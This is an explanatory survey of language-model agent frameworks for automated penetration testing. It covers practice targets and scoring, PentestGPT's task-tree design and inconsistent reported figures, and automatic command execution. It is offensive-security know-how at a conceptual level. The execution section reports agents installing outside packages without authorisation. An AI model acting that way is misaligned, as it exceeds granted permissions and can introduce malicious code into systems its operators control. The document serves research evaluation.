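# Language-model agent frameworks for penetration testing, from PentestGPT to multi-agent systems

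## Penetration testing, language-model agents and the targets used to measure them

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker uses them. It depends on scarce experts. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars and reports that about 71% of projects must be completed within a week.

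Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate part or all of penetration testing with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used framework for this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts 81 papers in and around the field, 66 of them from 2025 and the first half of 2026. The systems differ widely in design and reported success. To understand those differences, readers need to know what penetration testing involves and which practice targets stand in for real networks.

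### The phases of a test

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the tester and the client agree on rules and goals, and nobody attacks anything yet. Papers on language-model systems mostly concern the technical middle of the process and use finer names for it:

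- Reconnaissance is gathering information about the target, such as its addresses and the software it runs.
- Scanning is probing the machines to learn which services they offer and whether any has a known weakness.
- Exploitation is using a weakness to get in, or to make the system do something its owner did not intend.
- Privilege escalation is going from the limited rights of an ordinary account to those of an administrator.
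- Lateral movement is using one captured machine to reach others on the same network.

An automatic scanner stops after the second of these steps and can only list possible weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester confirms a weakness by exploiting it. A first success often gives the tester only partial access, along with new information, so NIST draws an arrow from attack back to discovery. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a broad search over everything exposed, then a deep push along whatever looks promising. The tester has to keep judging when to abandon a path, and much of the design work in this field aims to get a language model to make that judgement well.

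### What a framework adds to a language model

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. It can suggest a sensible next command from a description of a web server, but it cannot run the command or observe the result. Its training data ends at a fixed date, so it may have no information about a weakness published last month. It also has a limited context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once, and security tools print a lot of text.

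A framework is the code that makes up for these limits. It plans, runs tools, stores results and controls what goes into the model's next prompt. The model it calls is the backbone model, and the same framework can usually run on several different backbone models.

The simplest arrangement is the ReAct loop, which *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed for general tasks, not specifically for security. The model writes a thought about the situation and then names an action. The framework carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model then reads the longer text and repeats the process. In a penetration test, the model might write that a login page deserves a closer look and choose a tool call as its action. The observation would be whatever the page returned. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or a step limit.

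In symbols, before step *t* the model has the context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the whole history of observations *o* and actions *a*, and it chooses the next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation; the framework just appends it to the context, where it can guide later steps.

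A model that can reason can still benefit from access to outside information. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 of their model's attempts at multi-step factual questions by hand. When the model only reasoned, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures. When it could also search Wikipedia, they found no failures of that type. But 47% of the failures that remained were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The experiment used a 2022 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Both problems, inventing facts and repeating steps, also occur in penetration testing.

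The context in the formula contains everything that has happened, so it grows with every step, and a long test can fill it with old tool output. More elaborate frameworks therefore split the work. A planner chooses the next task without running tools, an executor turns the task into tool calls and runs them, and a summariser shortens the output before another component reads it. Some frameworks also add a searchable knowledge base of security documents or test scripts.

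Peng and colleagues use "agent" to mean a language model with a given role, its own context window and the power to decide its next step. A plain ReAct loop is one agent. In more complex systems, some authors count the summariser as a separate agent and others count it as part of one, so the label "multi-agent" does not reliably indicate what a system contains.

### The practice targets

Real penetration tests produce confidential reports about private systems, and nobody can rerun them to compare two frameworks, so researchers use deliberately vulnerable targets. Most of these borrow from capture-the-flag contests, a form of security training in which the player breaks into a system to find a secret string, the flag. Happe and Cito (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that the flag serves as proof of the break-in. It also makes scoring easy, since a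 program can compare two strings.

VulnHub offers vulnerable training machines for download, and Hack The Box hosts them online. Each machine is a complete operating system, usually running several services, and the attacker starts from outside and must gain full control. PentestGPT's benchmark uses 13 machines from the two sites. Attacking one of these machines involves most phases of a penetration test, but not lateral movement, which requires a second machine. Many of the machines also have published solutions that may be in a model's training data.

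**The XBOW web challenges.** XBOW, a company that builds an automated tester, paid several testing firms to write 104 new challenges. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the firms received a list of weakness types to cover and designed everything else themselves. XBOW kept the challenges private until releasing them in November 2024, and it included a canary string, a distinctive marker meant to help model developers exclude the files from their training data.

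Each challenge is a small web application in its own container, an isolated package of software. Deng and colleagues estimate in their 2026 paper that a typical challenge takes one to three steps. The set is therefore a good test of whether an agent can recognise and exploit a given flaw, but a poor test of whether it can plan a long attack. Top scores are also nearing the maximum, and the tool described in Redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab* had solved all 104 challenges by March 2026.

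**Rebuilt known vulnerabilities.** Publicly disclosed flaws in real software carry a catalogue number, called a CVE. Vulhub is a collection of containers that reproduce such flaws in the original software. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) combines 11 rebuilt CVEs from 2014 to 2024 with 22 simpler teaching tasks of the sort found in a security course. Rebuilt CVEs are attractive because the flaws are authentic. But Metasploit, a standard attack toolkit, already contains a working exploit for each of the 11, so the agent only has to find and apply a known method.

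An agent's success rate depends heavily on how much information it is given beforehand. In a 2024 experiment cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 recently disclosed vulnerabilities when it had the public description, and 7% when it did not. Success "on real CVEs" can therefore mean very different things in different papers.

**GOAD** (Game of Active Directory) is a model of a company network that runs Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organisations use to manage their users, computers and access rights. The main lab has five virtual machines in three domains and two forests, according to OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*. A domain is a group of accounts and computers managed together, and a forest is one or more domains that share a directory. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, by the lab's author, mayfly277, lists a parent domain with a child domain,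 a separate forest, a web server and two linked database servers.

An attacker has to carry passwords and access rights from one machine to the next, and Deng and colleagues say a successful attack takes five to ten chained steps. They consider GOAD the current benchmark closest to a realistic company network, but it still has far more weaknesses for its size than a real network should. Its makers, quoted in Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, describe a lab built with "a maximum of vulns".

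All four kinds of target leave out parts of a real test. The agent can rely on there being a way in because someone put it there, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness and a tester has to know when to stop looking. The targets also leave out physical break-ins and deception, such as phoning a help desk to ask for a password, although NIST lists both among the methods of real tests. Crashing a practice target does no harm, whereas a real test runs against systems that people are using. Capturing a flag proves entry but doesn't assess the written report, which is what the client pays for.

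Active defence is mostly missing too, though PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark that He and colleagues review, put web application firewalls in front of some of its targets. Every agent tested scored zero on those tasks. Agents have improved since, but their success rate on undefended targets can't be used to predict their success rate on defended ones. Happe and Cito give a similar warning about contest-style tasks in general. They also found that 16 of the 18 test sets they reviewed consisted of single-machine targets. The median set had only 15 tasks, so one extra success would raise an agent's score by almost seven percentage points.

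### How researchers keep score

The simplest measure is the number of targets an agent completes, either by submitting the flag or by gaining full control of the machine. This measure gives no partial credit, so an agent that fails on the last step scores zero, the same as one that never found the target.

Sub-task scores give partial credit. PentestGPT breaks its 13 machines into 182 steps, following published solutions and the NIST guide. Three certified testers attempted the machines independently to check the breakdown. AutoPenBench uses a progress rate, the number of milestones reached divided by the number in the task. Its easiest administrator-access task has eight milestones, from locating the machine to submitting the flag. An agent that gains administrator rights but never reads the flag has reached six and scores 0.75. A language model compares the agent's log with the milestones,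 and a person can correct its mistakes.

Partial credit helps show where an agent gets stuck, but the scores can't be compared across papers because, as Happe and Cito found, researchers have no common definition of a sub-task. One author may count as a single step what another counts as three. An agent can also get a high sub-task score while completing very few targets, if it does the routine early steps on every target but rarely manages the decisive one.

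Then there is chance. The same agent can solve a target on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so researchers run several tries, and they have more than one way to combine them. Pass@*k* counts a target as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. The mean counts the share of all tries that succeed. Take an invented agent with ten targets and three tries at each:

| Targets | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Solved at least once | Successful tries |
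|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy ones | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Three uncertain ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| Three it cannot do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |
| All ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 of 30 |

The agent's pass@3 is 70% and its mean is 50%, though no single run exceeded 50%. The gap comes entirely from targets that the agent solves in some runs but not others. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a one-in-three chance becomes about 70% after three tries. Pass@*k* is a fair measure for someone who can repeat the test, while the mean is a better guide to the result of a single run. Comparing one paper's pass@3 with another's mean is therefore misleading. The gap can also be small. Deng and colleagues report a peak of 91% and a mean of 89% for their own system on the XBOW set.

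### The Peng comparison

In most papers, the researchers choose the targets and the backbone model used to test their new framework. The April 2026 study by Peng and colleagues is the main attempt to hold both fixed. It ran 13 open-source frameworks and two baselines on the same 22 XBOW challenges. The baselines were two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with a simple prompt and a specified set of tools. The study used a version of PentestGPT modified to run without a human operator.

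Every framework used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 as its backbone model in the main comparison; separate experiments swapped in other models. Each system attempted every challenge twice, and before each attempt the researchers cleared the agent's history and restored the target to its original state. A success required the exact flag. It earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one:

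| Difficulty | Challenges | Points per flag | Maximum over two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 2 | 36 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 54 |
| Hard | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 22 | | 130 |

Both runs count, so the total behaves like a weighted mean rather than pass@2. Hard challenges are overrepresented, at 4 of the 22 here against 8 of the 104 in the full set by Redpick's count, and each is worth more points, so together they carry nearly a third of the total. One lucky run on a hard challenge is worth 5 points, so a 5-point gap between two frameworks means little.

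The researchers mostly kept each framework's default step limit, so some systems may have been allowed more steps than others. They also excluded challenges they considered pure puzzles. All 22 challenges they used are web applications, so the scores cannot show how a framework would perform on a network like GOAD.

The study stands out for its manual log review, in which more than 15 people with security training read more than 1,500 logs over more than four months, including 660 from the main comparison. A log can show which components helped or hindered the agent and whether it really carried out the attack, whereas a flag shows only that the agent succeeded.

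## PentestGPT: three modules and a task tree

In 2023, Deng and colleagues studied how far a chatbot could get in a penetration test if a person carried out whatever it advised. They designed PentestGPT to address the failures they saw, and presented the final paper at a security conference in August 2024. The models they tested have long been superseded, so their scores are out of date, but later frameworks still divide planning, execution and summarising in much the same way.

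### The study that came first

The benchmark has 13 machines: seven easy ones with 77 sub-tasks in total, four medium ones with 71 and two hard ones with 34. Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard through the ordinary chat services. A certified penetration tester described the target to the model, then repeatedly did what it recommended, reported the result and asked for the next step until the model finished or got stuck. The testers had to follow the advice exactly, even when they could see it was wrong, and report results without comment.

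The tester still sometimes used their own skill. When a model recommended a program with a graphical interface, the tester operated it from experience and then described each step in words. When a model gave instructions that would have worked in an older version of a tool, the tester adapted them. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they mean that the scores don't measure the models' abilities alone. The researchers did, however, tell the models not to use automatic vulnerability scanners, because they wanted to measure the models' own abilities.

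Each model had five tries at each machine, for 195 tries in all. Deng and colleagues reported pass@5 scores, counting a machine or sub-task as completed if at least one of the five tries succeeded.

GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks and five of the 13 machines, four of them easy and one medium. Bard completed 50 sub-tasks and two machines, and GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks and one machine. No model completed a hard machine. Hard machines often contain services that look vulnerable but aren't, and the real way in may be a flaw that standard tools cannot exploit automatically.

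All three models were good at the routine early work, each completing nine of the 12 sub-tasks that involved finding out which services a machine offers. GPT-4 also completed eight of the 11 sub-tasks that required a small program for controlling the captured machine. It completed only five of the 18 code-analysis sub-tasks in Deng and colleagues' tests, although they count reading source code among the models' strengths.

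The researchers then compared the models' advice with published solutions and counted the unnecessary operations. The most common was guessing passwords by brute force, which the three models suggested 235 times in total, followed by trying known vulnerabilities, with 81 suggestions. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned to favor brute force from reports of real incidents, many of which involve cracked passwords.

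They also went through the failed tries by hand and sorted the causes:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earlier context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

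The causes add up to 285, more than the number of tries, so one failed try could have several.

Lost context means that the model no longer took earlier results into account. A penetration test often depends on combining small findings from different services, perhaps many steps apart, and the earlier finding may have dropped out of the context window by the time it is needed. It is unclear how tight the limit was for GPT-4, because Deng and colleagues give its window as 32,000 tokens (word fragments) when they describe the set-up and as 8,000 when they explain the lost context.

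The models also focused too much on the latest task. They kept testing whichever service had come up last and rarely returned to another until they had tried every approach they could generate, whereas human testers start with a broad search. Deng and colleagues attribute this to language models attending mostly to the beginning and end of their input. Combined with the lost context, it left the models stuck on one service, without track of the others.

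Wrong commands were a more local problem. The models usually named a suitable tool but got its settings wrong, and they sometimes made up a tool or part of one.

PentestGPT addresses these three problems. It has no component for building exploits, although trouble building exploits caused more of GPT-4's failures than wrong commands did. The effect of this omission appears later, in the results on hard machines.

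### A plan written as a tree

PentestGPT replaces the single conversation used in the study with three modules. Each module has its own session (a separate conversation with the language model) and so its own context window. The design is based on a human team in which a director decides what needs doing and each tester works on one task without following the whole project.

The reasoning module is the planner. It counters lost context by keeping a written record of the whole test, and fixation by comparing all the open tasks before picking one. The generation module turns the chosen task into exact instructions, working out the steps first to reduce wrong commands. It fills only part of the executor role because a person still has to run the commands. The parsing module is the summariser, and it also helps counter lost context.

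The planner's written record is the task tree. Deng and colleagues adapted it from attack trees, the diagrams that security specialists use to lay out possible ways into a system. Formally, a task tree is a pair

*T* = (*N*, *A*),

where *N* is a set of nodes and *A* is a function that gives each node *n* a set of attributes *A*(*n*). One node, the root, has no parent. Every other node has exactly one parent, and any node can have any number of children. An attribute is a pair (*a*, *v*) of a name and a value, such as (status, to do). Nodes need not have the same attributes, so a finished scan can carry its findings while an untried task carries only its status. A node without children is a leaf.

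The framework writes the tree as an indented, numbered list. This example simplifies one from the paper. The first scan has found three services, and the planner's tree reads:

```
1  Reconnaissance (ongoing)
   1.1  Find open services (done: three found)
   1.2  Identify the software behind them (to do)
2  Testing
```

After the person has carried out task 1.2 and reported the result, the tree becomes:

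```
1  Reconnaissance
   1.1  Find open services (done: three found)
   1.2  Identify the software behind them
        (done: two identified, one blocked)
2  Testing
   2.1  Examine the web server (to do)
   2.2  Look for known flaws in the remote-login service (to do)
```

The attributes of task 1.2 have changed, and task 2, previously a leaf, now has two children. The finding about the blocked service stays on the list however long the test lasts. A plain chatbot would have had it in its chat history and might have lost it.

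Every update asks the model to rewrite its own plan, which gives it a chance to corrupt the plan. Deng and colleagues therefore describe a check after each update: only leaves may have changed. Their reasoning is that a single action settles a single lowest-level task, so if the upper part of the tree looks different afterwards, the model has probably made something up. Let *T* be the tree before the update and *T*′ = (*N*′, *A*′) the tree after it. A strict version of the rule would require that every node in *N* is still in *N*′ with the same parent, and that

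*A*′(*n*) = *A*(*n*) for every *n* in *N* that had children before the update.

The update may still add new leaves. If the check fails, the framework returns the tree to the model for correction. The paper's example does not follow the rule exactly, since the word "ongoing" disappears from task 1, which has children.

A program could make this comparison in a few lines if it had the tree as structured data. But *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha et al., 2024) points out that PentestGPT stores the tree only as ordinary text. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi et al., 2025) reports that the framework has no function that performs the leaf check. The safeguard described in the PentestGPT paper seems to be missing from the software that other people used. In practice, the same model wrote and maintained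 the plan, and no code would detect a finding it left out while rewriting the tree.

### One full cycle

According to the paper, after the reasoning module produces the second tree above, it checks the update and lists the open tasks, here 2.1 and 2.2. It then estimates which is more likely to lead to a break-in and selects that one. In the original example, the model chose the web server on the grounds that web services tend to have more weaknesses. Deng and colleagues wrote a separate set of prompts for each of the four stages (writing the tree, checking it, listing candidates and choosing), so the model has to consider the alternatives before choosing, a step the study's chatbots had skipped.

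The generation module then opens a fresh session for the chosen task, which keeps earlier tasks out of this session and this task's details out of the planner's. The module first expands the task into smaller steps, using a prompt that asks which tools are available, and then turns each step into either an exact command or a description of what to do in a graphical program. This applies chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Deng and colleagues expected it to reduce invented commands because the model decides what to do before working out the syntax.

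The person then carries out the instructions, because PentestGPT cannot interact with the target directly. The person can also question the plan through active feedback. The framework copies the planner's context, including the tree, into a new session and answers questions there, so that a long discussion doesn't disturb the original context. The tree changes only if the person explicitly requests it. Deng and colleagues considered this human check necessary because they did not expect the tree verification to catch every error.

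Finally, the person pastes in the result and labels the text as tool output, a raw web page, source code or a statement of what they want to do next. The parsing module condenses the text using prompts specific to that category. The reasoning module uses the shortened version to update the tree, and the cycle starts again.

Deng and colleagues considered three simpler remedies for lost context. The first was a model with a larger context window, but a single tool can print thousands of tokens, and they expected that even a model with room for everything would still give more weight to the latest part. The second was to store all tool output in a database and retrieve passages by similarity of meaning. They found that results from security tools often look nearly alike and differ only in small details, so the search tended to return the wrong ones. The third was to extract the important facts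 with hand-written rules, but they judged the range of possible outputs too wide for that to be practical.

### Results against the models alone

Using GPT-4, PentestGPT completed six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone completed four easy machines and one medium one.

| System | Easy machines (7) | Medium machines (4) | Hard machines (2) | Sub-tasks (182) |
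|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4 | 1 | 0 | 87 or 95 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 138 |

The best-known figure from the paper is a 228.6% increase in completed sub-tasks, from 42 with GPT-3.5 alone to 138 with PentestGPT running on GPT-4. That increase reflects both the framework and a much better model. PentestGPT running on GPT-3.5 completed only 19% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 alone.

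The other headline figure, 58.6%, is a fairer comparison because both sides use GPT-4. It is the gain from 87 sub-tasks to 138. However, Deng and colleagues report 95 sub-tasks for GPT-4 in the final version of their exploratory study. An earlier version gave 87 in both the study and the comparison, so they appear to have revised the study's results before publication without updating the comparison. Measured from 95, the gain is 45%. PentestGPT's count might also have changed if they had revised it in the same way, so the true gain could be slightly different.

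Whichever baseline is used, the framework improved GPT-4's results much more than GPT-3.5's. This is plausible because the framework relies on the model to keep the task tree in order and judge which task is promising, so a model that does this badly ends up following a bad plan.

More than half of the extra sub-tasks came from the four medium machines, where PentestGPT completed 57 sub-tasks, compared with 27 for GPT-4 in the original count. A better record of past findings probably helped most there because these machines need longer attacks than the easy ones. On the hard machines, PentestGPT completed 12 sub-tasks and GPT-4 completed eight. Deng and colleagues explain that PentestGPT adds no knowledge of vulnerabilities to the model, and that hard machines often require a tester to modify a tool or write a new one.

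The number of machines is too small to be strong evidence on its own. If PentestGPT solved every machine that GPT-4 solved and three more, for example, all three differences would favor PentestGPT by chance one time in eight even if the framework had no effect. The sub-task counts are somewhat better evidence, though sub-tasks on the same machine depend on each other.

The design does work as intended in one example, a VulnHub machine called Hackable II, where the attacker has to combine a service that accepts uploaded files with another that displays them. GPT-4 alone found the upload weakness but never connected it with the second service. PentestGPT surveyed both services before going deeper into either, and identified that the same files appeared in both places. Each task in the tree has only one parent, so the tree cannot record such a link. The model made the connection because it could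 read both branches together.

PentestGPT still needed trial and error on that machine, where seven of the full tree's 19 numbered operations carry notes such as "fail" or "not vulnerable". It also kept some of its backbone model's weaknesses. It always tried to guess passwords for the remote-login service before looking for vulnerabilities. It could not interpret images, and it struggled to write exploit code within a few attempts. On one target it collected a list of names but failed to suggest using them to build a list of likely passwords, which a human tester might routinely do.

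Published solutions in the training data may also have inflated these scores. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether it knew the target, which is a weak test for contamination because a model can reproduce parts of a text without being able to report having seen it. They also write in the final paper that the benchmark consists of machines launched after 2021, beyond the models' training data, but in the earlier version they write only that it includes such machines. Contamination would also have raised the scores of GPT-4 without PentestGPT, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

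### Removing one module at a time

To see what each module contributed, Deng and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-4. They switched off one module at a time and repeated the benchmark:

| Version | Easy machines | Medium machines | Sub-tasks | Share of full system's sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PentestGPT | 6 | 2 | 138 | 100% |
| Without parsing | 5 | 1 | 115 | 83% |
| Without generation | 4 | 1 | 100 | 72% |
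| Without reasoning | 4 | 0 | 74 | 53.6% |

Removing the reasoning module reduced performance the most. With only the other two modules, PentestGPT completed fewer sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone, whether GPT-4's count is taken as 87 or 95.

Performance dropped because, without a planner, the system went back to the single conversation of the exploratory study, where the generation module buried earlier results under expanded steps and additional sub-tasks. The prompts were also a poor fit, because Deng and colleagues had written them for a system with a planner. The experiment is good evidence that detailed instructions can hurt performance when nothing keeps track of the overall plan. It is less useful for measuring the value of the task tree, since the mismatched prompts probably account for part of the drop.

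In the version without a generation module, the planner still kept its tree but had to write the commands itself, in the same session. It completed only 5 or 13 more sub-tasks than plain GPT-4 (100 in total) and no additional machines. A written plan therefore helped little by itself, but helped a lot when a separate session handled the details.

Removing the parsing module reduced performance the least. Deng and colleagues call the drop slight and explain that a 32,000-token window could usually hold a tool's full output, and that the planner preserved the important findings anyway. "Slight" describes the drop in sub-tasks better than the drop in machines, where the number completed fell from eight to six. But with only 13 machines and this much chance involved, a difference of two is not strong evidence that the module was essential.

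PentestGPT's modules depend on one another, so its improvement over plain GPT-4 can't be divided into a fixed share for each module. Removing the modules one at a time reduces the number of completed sub-tasks by 23, 38 and 64, a total of 125, but the full system completed at most 51 more than plain GPT-4. The generation module, for example, improves results when the system has a planner but worsens them when it doesn't.

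### Live machines and a contest

Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT with GPT-4 on ten machines that were active on Hack The Box at the time, five easy and five medium. Hack The Box had released these recently, so the models were less likely to have seen solutions. PentestGPT got five tries at each machine, and the machine counted as completed if any try captured the administrator's flag.

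Deng and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the machines PentestGPT completed. They report four in the introduction, five in the main text (four easy and one medium), and six in the bottom line of their table. In the earlier version, they reported eight (three easy and five medium) beside a table with ticks for five.

The individual rows of the final table settle the matter as far as anything can:

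| Machine | Difficulty | Successful tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sau | Easy | 5 of 5 |
| PC | Easy | 4 of 5 |
| Pilgrimage | Easy | 3 of 5 |
| MonitorsTwo | Easy | 3 of 5 |
| Agile | Medium | 2 of 5 |
| The other five | One easy, four medium | 0 of 25 |
| All ten | | 17 of 50 |

Five machines had at least one success, so the pass@5 score is 50%, while the mean over all tries is 34%.

The wrong total also affected the average cost per target. The tests cost 131.50 US dollars in model fees, and Deng and colleagues give an average of about 21.90 dollars, which is the fees divided by six. The average is 26.30 dollars for the five machines that PentestGPT actually completed, or 13.15 dollars for all ten. In the earlier version, they add that this is far cheaper than hiring human testers, but the fees do not cover the time of the person who had to run every command.

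The contest figures are also inconsistent. Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT on the 21 puzzles from PicoMini, a capture-the-flag contest, after the event. They give its score as 1,500 points out of 4,200 in the introduction but as 1,400 in the main text. In their table, the nine puzzles it solved are worth 1,400 points and all 21 are worth 5,600, so both the 1,500 score and the 4,200 maximum are wrong.

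The PentestGPT paper ranks the result 24th among 248 teams. PentestGPT had five tries at each puzzle and did not compete alongside those teams, so the rank is only a rough indication of difficulty. It solved nine of the 21 puzzles, two of them in only one of the five tries, and succeeded in 26 of 105 tries overall.

These slips don't change the broad result that PentestGPT could complete some easy machines reliably and a medium one occasionally, but they do show that nobody reconciled the numbers before publication. The caption under the ablation results even describes measurements of code coverage and bug detection, which are unrelated to this study. Any figure quoted from the paper is worth checking against the rows of the tables.

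### Independent tests of the design

Isozaki and colleagues tested PentestGPT on a new benchmark of 13 VulnHub machines with 152 tasks. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are stronger than the models in the original study, and tried to minimize human involvement with written rules for what the person could do. A task normally failed after five unsuccessful suggestions. The person then gave the model the correct command and its outcome so that the test could continue.

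Both models failed at least one task on every machine. Summed across the published categories, GPT-4o completed 52 of the 152 tasks (34%) and Llama completed 65 (43%). PentestGPT with the older GPT-4 had completed 76% of the sub-tasks in its own benchmark. But the machines were different, and Isozaki and colleagues ran each test only once, while the original scores were probably the best of several tries. The gap therefore can't show how much of the original success came from the human operator, though it does show that the scores depended heavily on the rules of the test.

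Both models still lost context, even though they now had windows of 128,000 tokens. Isozaki and colleagues attribute this to the framework, which gave each module only the last five exchanges along with the new input. On one machine, GPT-4o had lost track of a remote-login service by the time it obtained a password for it. The task tree was designed to prevent this kind of failure, but because it was plain text, it preserved only what the model copied into each new version. The framework had no other record of anything more than five exchanges old.

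A small follow-up experiment supports this explanation. PentestGPT with Llama completed 9 of 21 tasks across two machines. Isozaki and colleagues then made three changes, each on top of the previous ones. Adding a running summary of everything important so far raised the total to 11, replacing the text tree with a structured to-do list raised it to 12, and adding a searchable collection of security notes raised it to 14. Each version was run only once, so the individual gains of one or two tasks could be luck. The model also filled the to-do list with unpromising tasks and then kept working through them.

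Nakano and colleagues went further by having ordinary code, rather than the model, keep the task tree. The tree is fixed and contains 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The model can only choose the next task from those the tree allows. The researchers compared this system with PentestGPT on ten Hack The Box machines with 103 sub-tasks.

Llama 3 8B, a small model, completed 13.5% of sub-tasks under PentestGPT and 71.8% with the fixed tree. Gemini 1.5's completion rate rose from 16.5% to 72.8%. GPT-4 improved only slightly, from 75.7% to 78.6%, and completed five of the ten machines with either system, but it needed fewer calls with the fixed tree, about seven per completed sub-task instead of 19.

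According to the logs, the weaker models did so badly with PentestGPT because they often wrote a new tree from scratch instead of updating the old one, and then recommended a scan that the person had already done. An attempt ended after three repetitive or unhelpful answers in a row, so many of these ended almost immediately. This fits the small gain that Deng and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5. The fixed tree supplied both reliable bookkeeping and a ready-made sequence of techniques, and either could have produced the improvement. The sequence wouldn't help with an attack that requires a technique outside it.

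The human operator's contribution remains the hardest part of the original results to assess. Isozaki and colleagues found no clear statement of how much the operators were allowed to do in the PentestGPT evaluation. They also watched a demonstration video in which Deng solves a Hack The Box machine with the tool. Deng worked out without its help that a firewall was blocking a scan, picked out the useful part of the output before passing it on, and wrote and ran a script based on a published exploit without asking the model. The testers in the benchmark may have been stricter than Deng was in the video. Still, because the framework only gives advice, its performance can't be cleanly separated from that of the person following it. The current PentestGPT runs its tools without a human operator, and the three-session design of Deng and colleagues remains available as a separate legacy version.

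## From suggested commands to automatic execution

The original PentestGPT relied on a person at the keyboard to notice when a program had hung, enter any input it needed, pick out the useful part of its output and decide when the test was over. To make a framework run by itself, designers had to write code for these jobs or leave them to the model.

### Planner, executor and perceptor

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes any automated penetration testing system as a combination of a planner, an executor and a perceptor. The perceptor converts the results of each action, such as scan reports, web pages and error messages, into a form the planner can use.

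A perceptor does more than a summariser because its output has to fit the planner's format. If the planner keeps a task tree, for example, the perceptor has to turn a scan report into a change to the tree. If the planner is a model reading text, the raw tool output can go straight into its context and the framework needs no perceptor.

In the original PentestGPT, the user and two modules share the perceptor's role. The user chooses what to paste in, the parsing module condenses it, and the reasoning module writes it into the tree.

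The table below simplifies part of Wang and colleagues' classification. VulnBot, PentestAgent and CAI are later frameworks that run their own commands.

| Framework | Planner | Executor | Perceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | Model with a task tree | Model writes commands, person runs them | Model |
| VulnBot | Model with a task graph | Agents that can look up previous tasks | Model |
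| PentestAgent | Model that matches known vulnerabilities to exploits | Agents that can look up code snippets | Model |
| CAI | Model | Several agents with tools | None |

The scheme is useful for comparing how frameworks pass information around. But it doesn't specify which component should detect a stalled command or end the test, and many automatic frameworks do both badly.

### Running commands without a person

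Most frameworks connect the model to its tools through function calling. The model writes a tool's name and settings in a fixed format, and the framework runs the tool and returns the result. Some frameworks use the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that puts tools in separate services with a common interface. PTFusion, a framework described by Peng and colleagues, gives its reconnaissance and attack agents separate services, so neither can use the other's tools.

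Commands written by a model can damage the computer they run on, so frameworks usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. Peng and colleagues found that VulnBot and an automated version of PentestGPT installed outside software packages without authorisation, which could have brought malicious code into the test environment. A sandbox can reduce harm to the tester's own systems, but it can't protect the target, because the agent has to be able to reach it.

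Commands can also get stuck. In one run, VulnBot failed to install a program and then tried to use it anyway. The operating system displayed a prompt offering to install the missing program, but VulnBot kept waiting for the command to finish instead of answering. According to Peng and colleagues, most executors only monitor what a program prints and cannot tell when it is waiting for input. VulnBot moves on after 120 seconds, its time limit per command, but these waits helped raise its average time on the easy challenges it solved to 57 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for Claude Code with a simple prompt.

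Some general-purpose coding agents handle stalled commands better. Wang and colleagues observed Claude Code stopping them and trying something else, sometimes while another task was still running. Codex and Gemini Code Assist could stay stuck on the same command for long periods, and they kept pausing to ask for a decision despite explicit instructions not to. The tests used 2025 models, so the results may not apply to current versions.

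Too much tool output can be as harmful as none. CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring framework in the Peng comparison, once tried every possible value of a user number on a web page in a single tool call, and the session crashed because the result was larger than the model's context window. The framework needed to limit the output before passing it to the model. Summarising the earlier history would not have helped, because the new result alone was too long.

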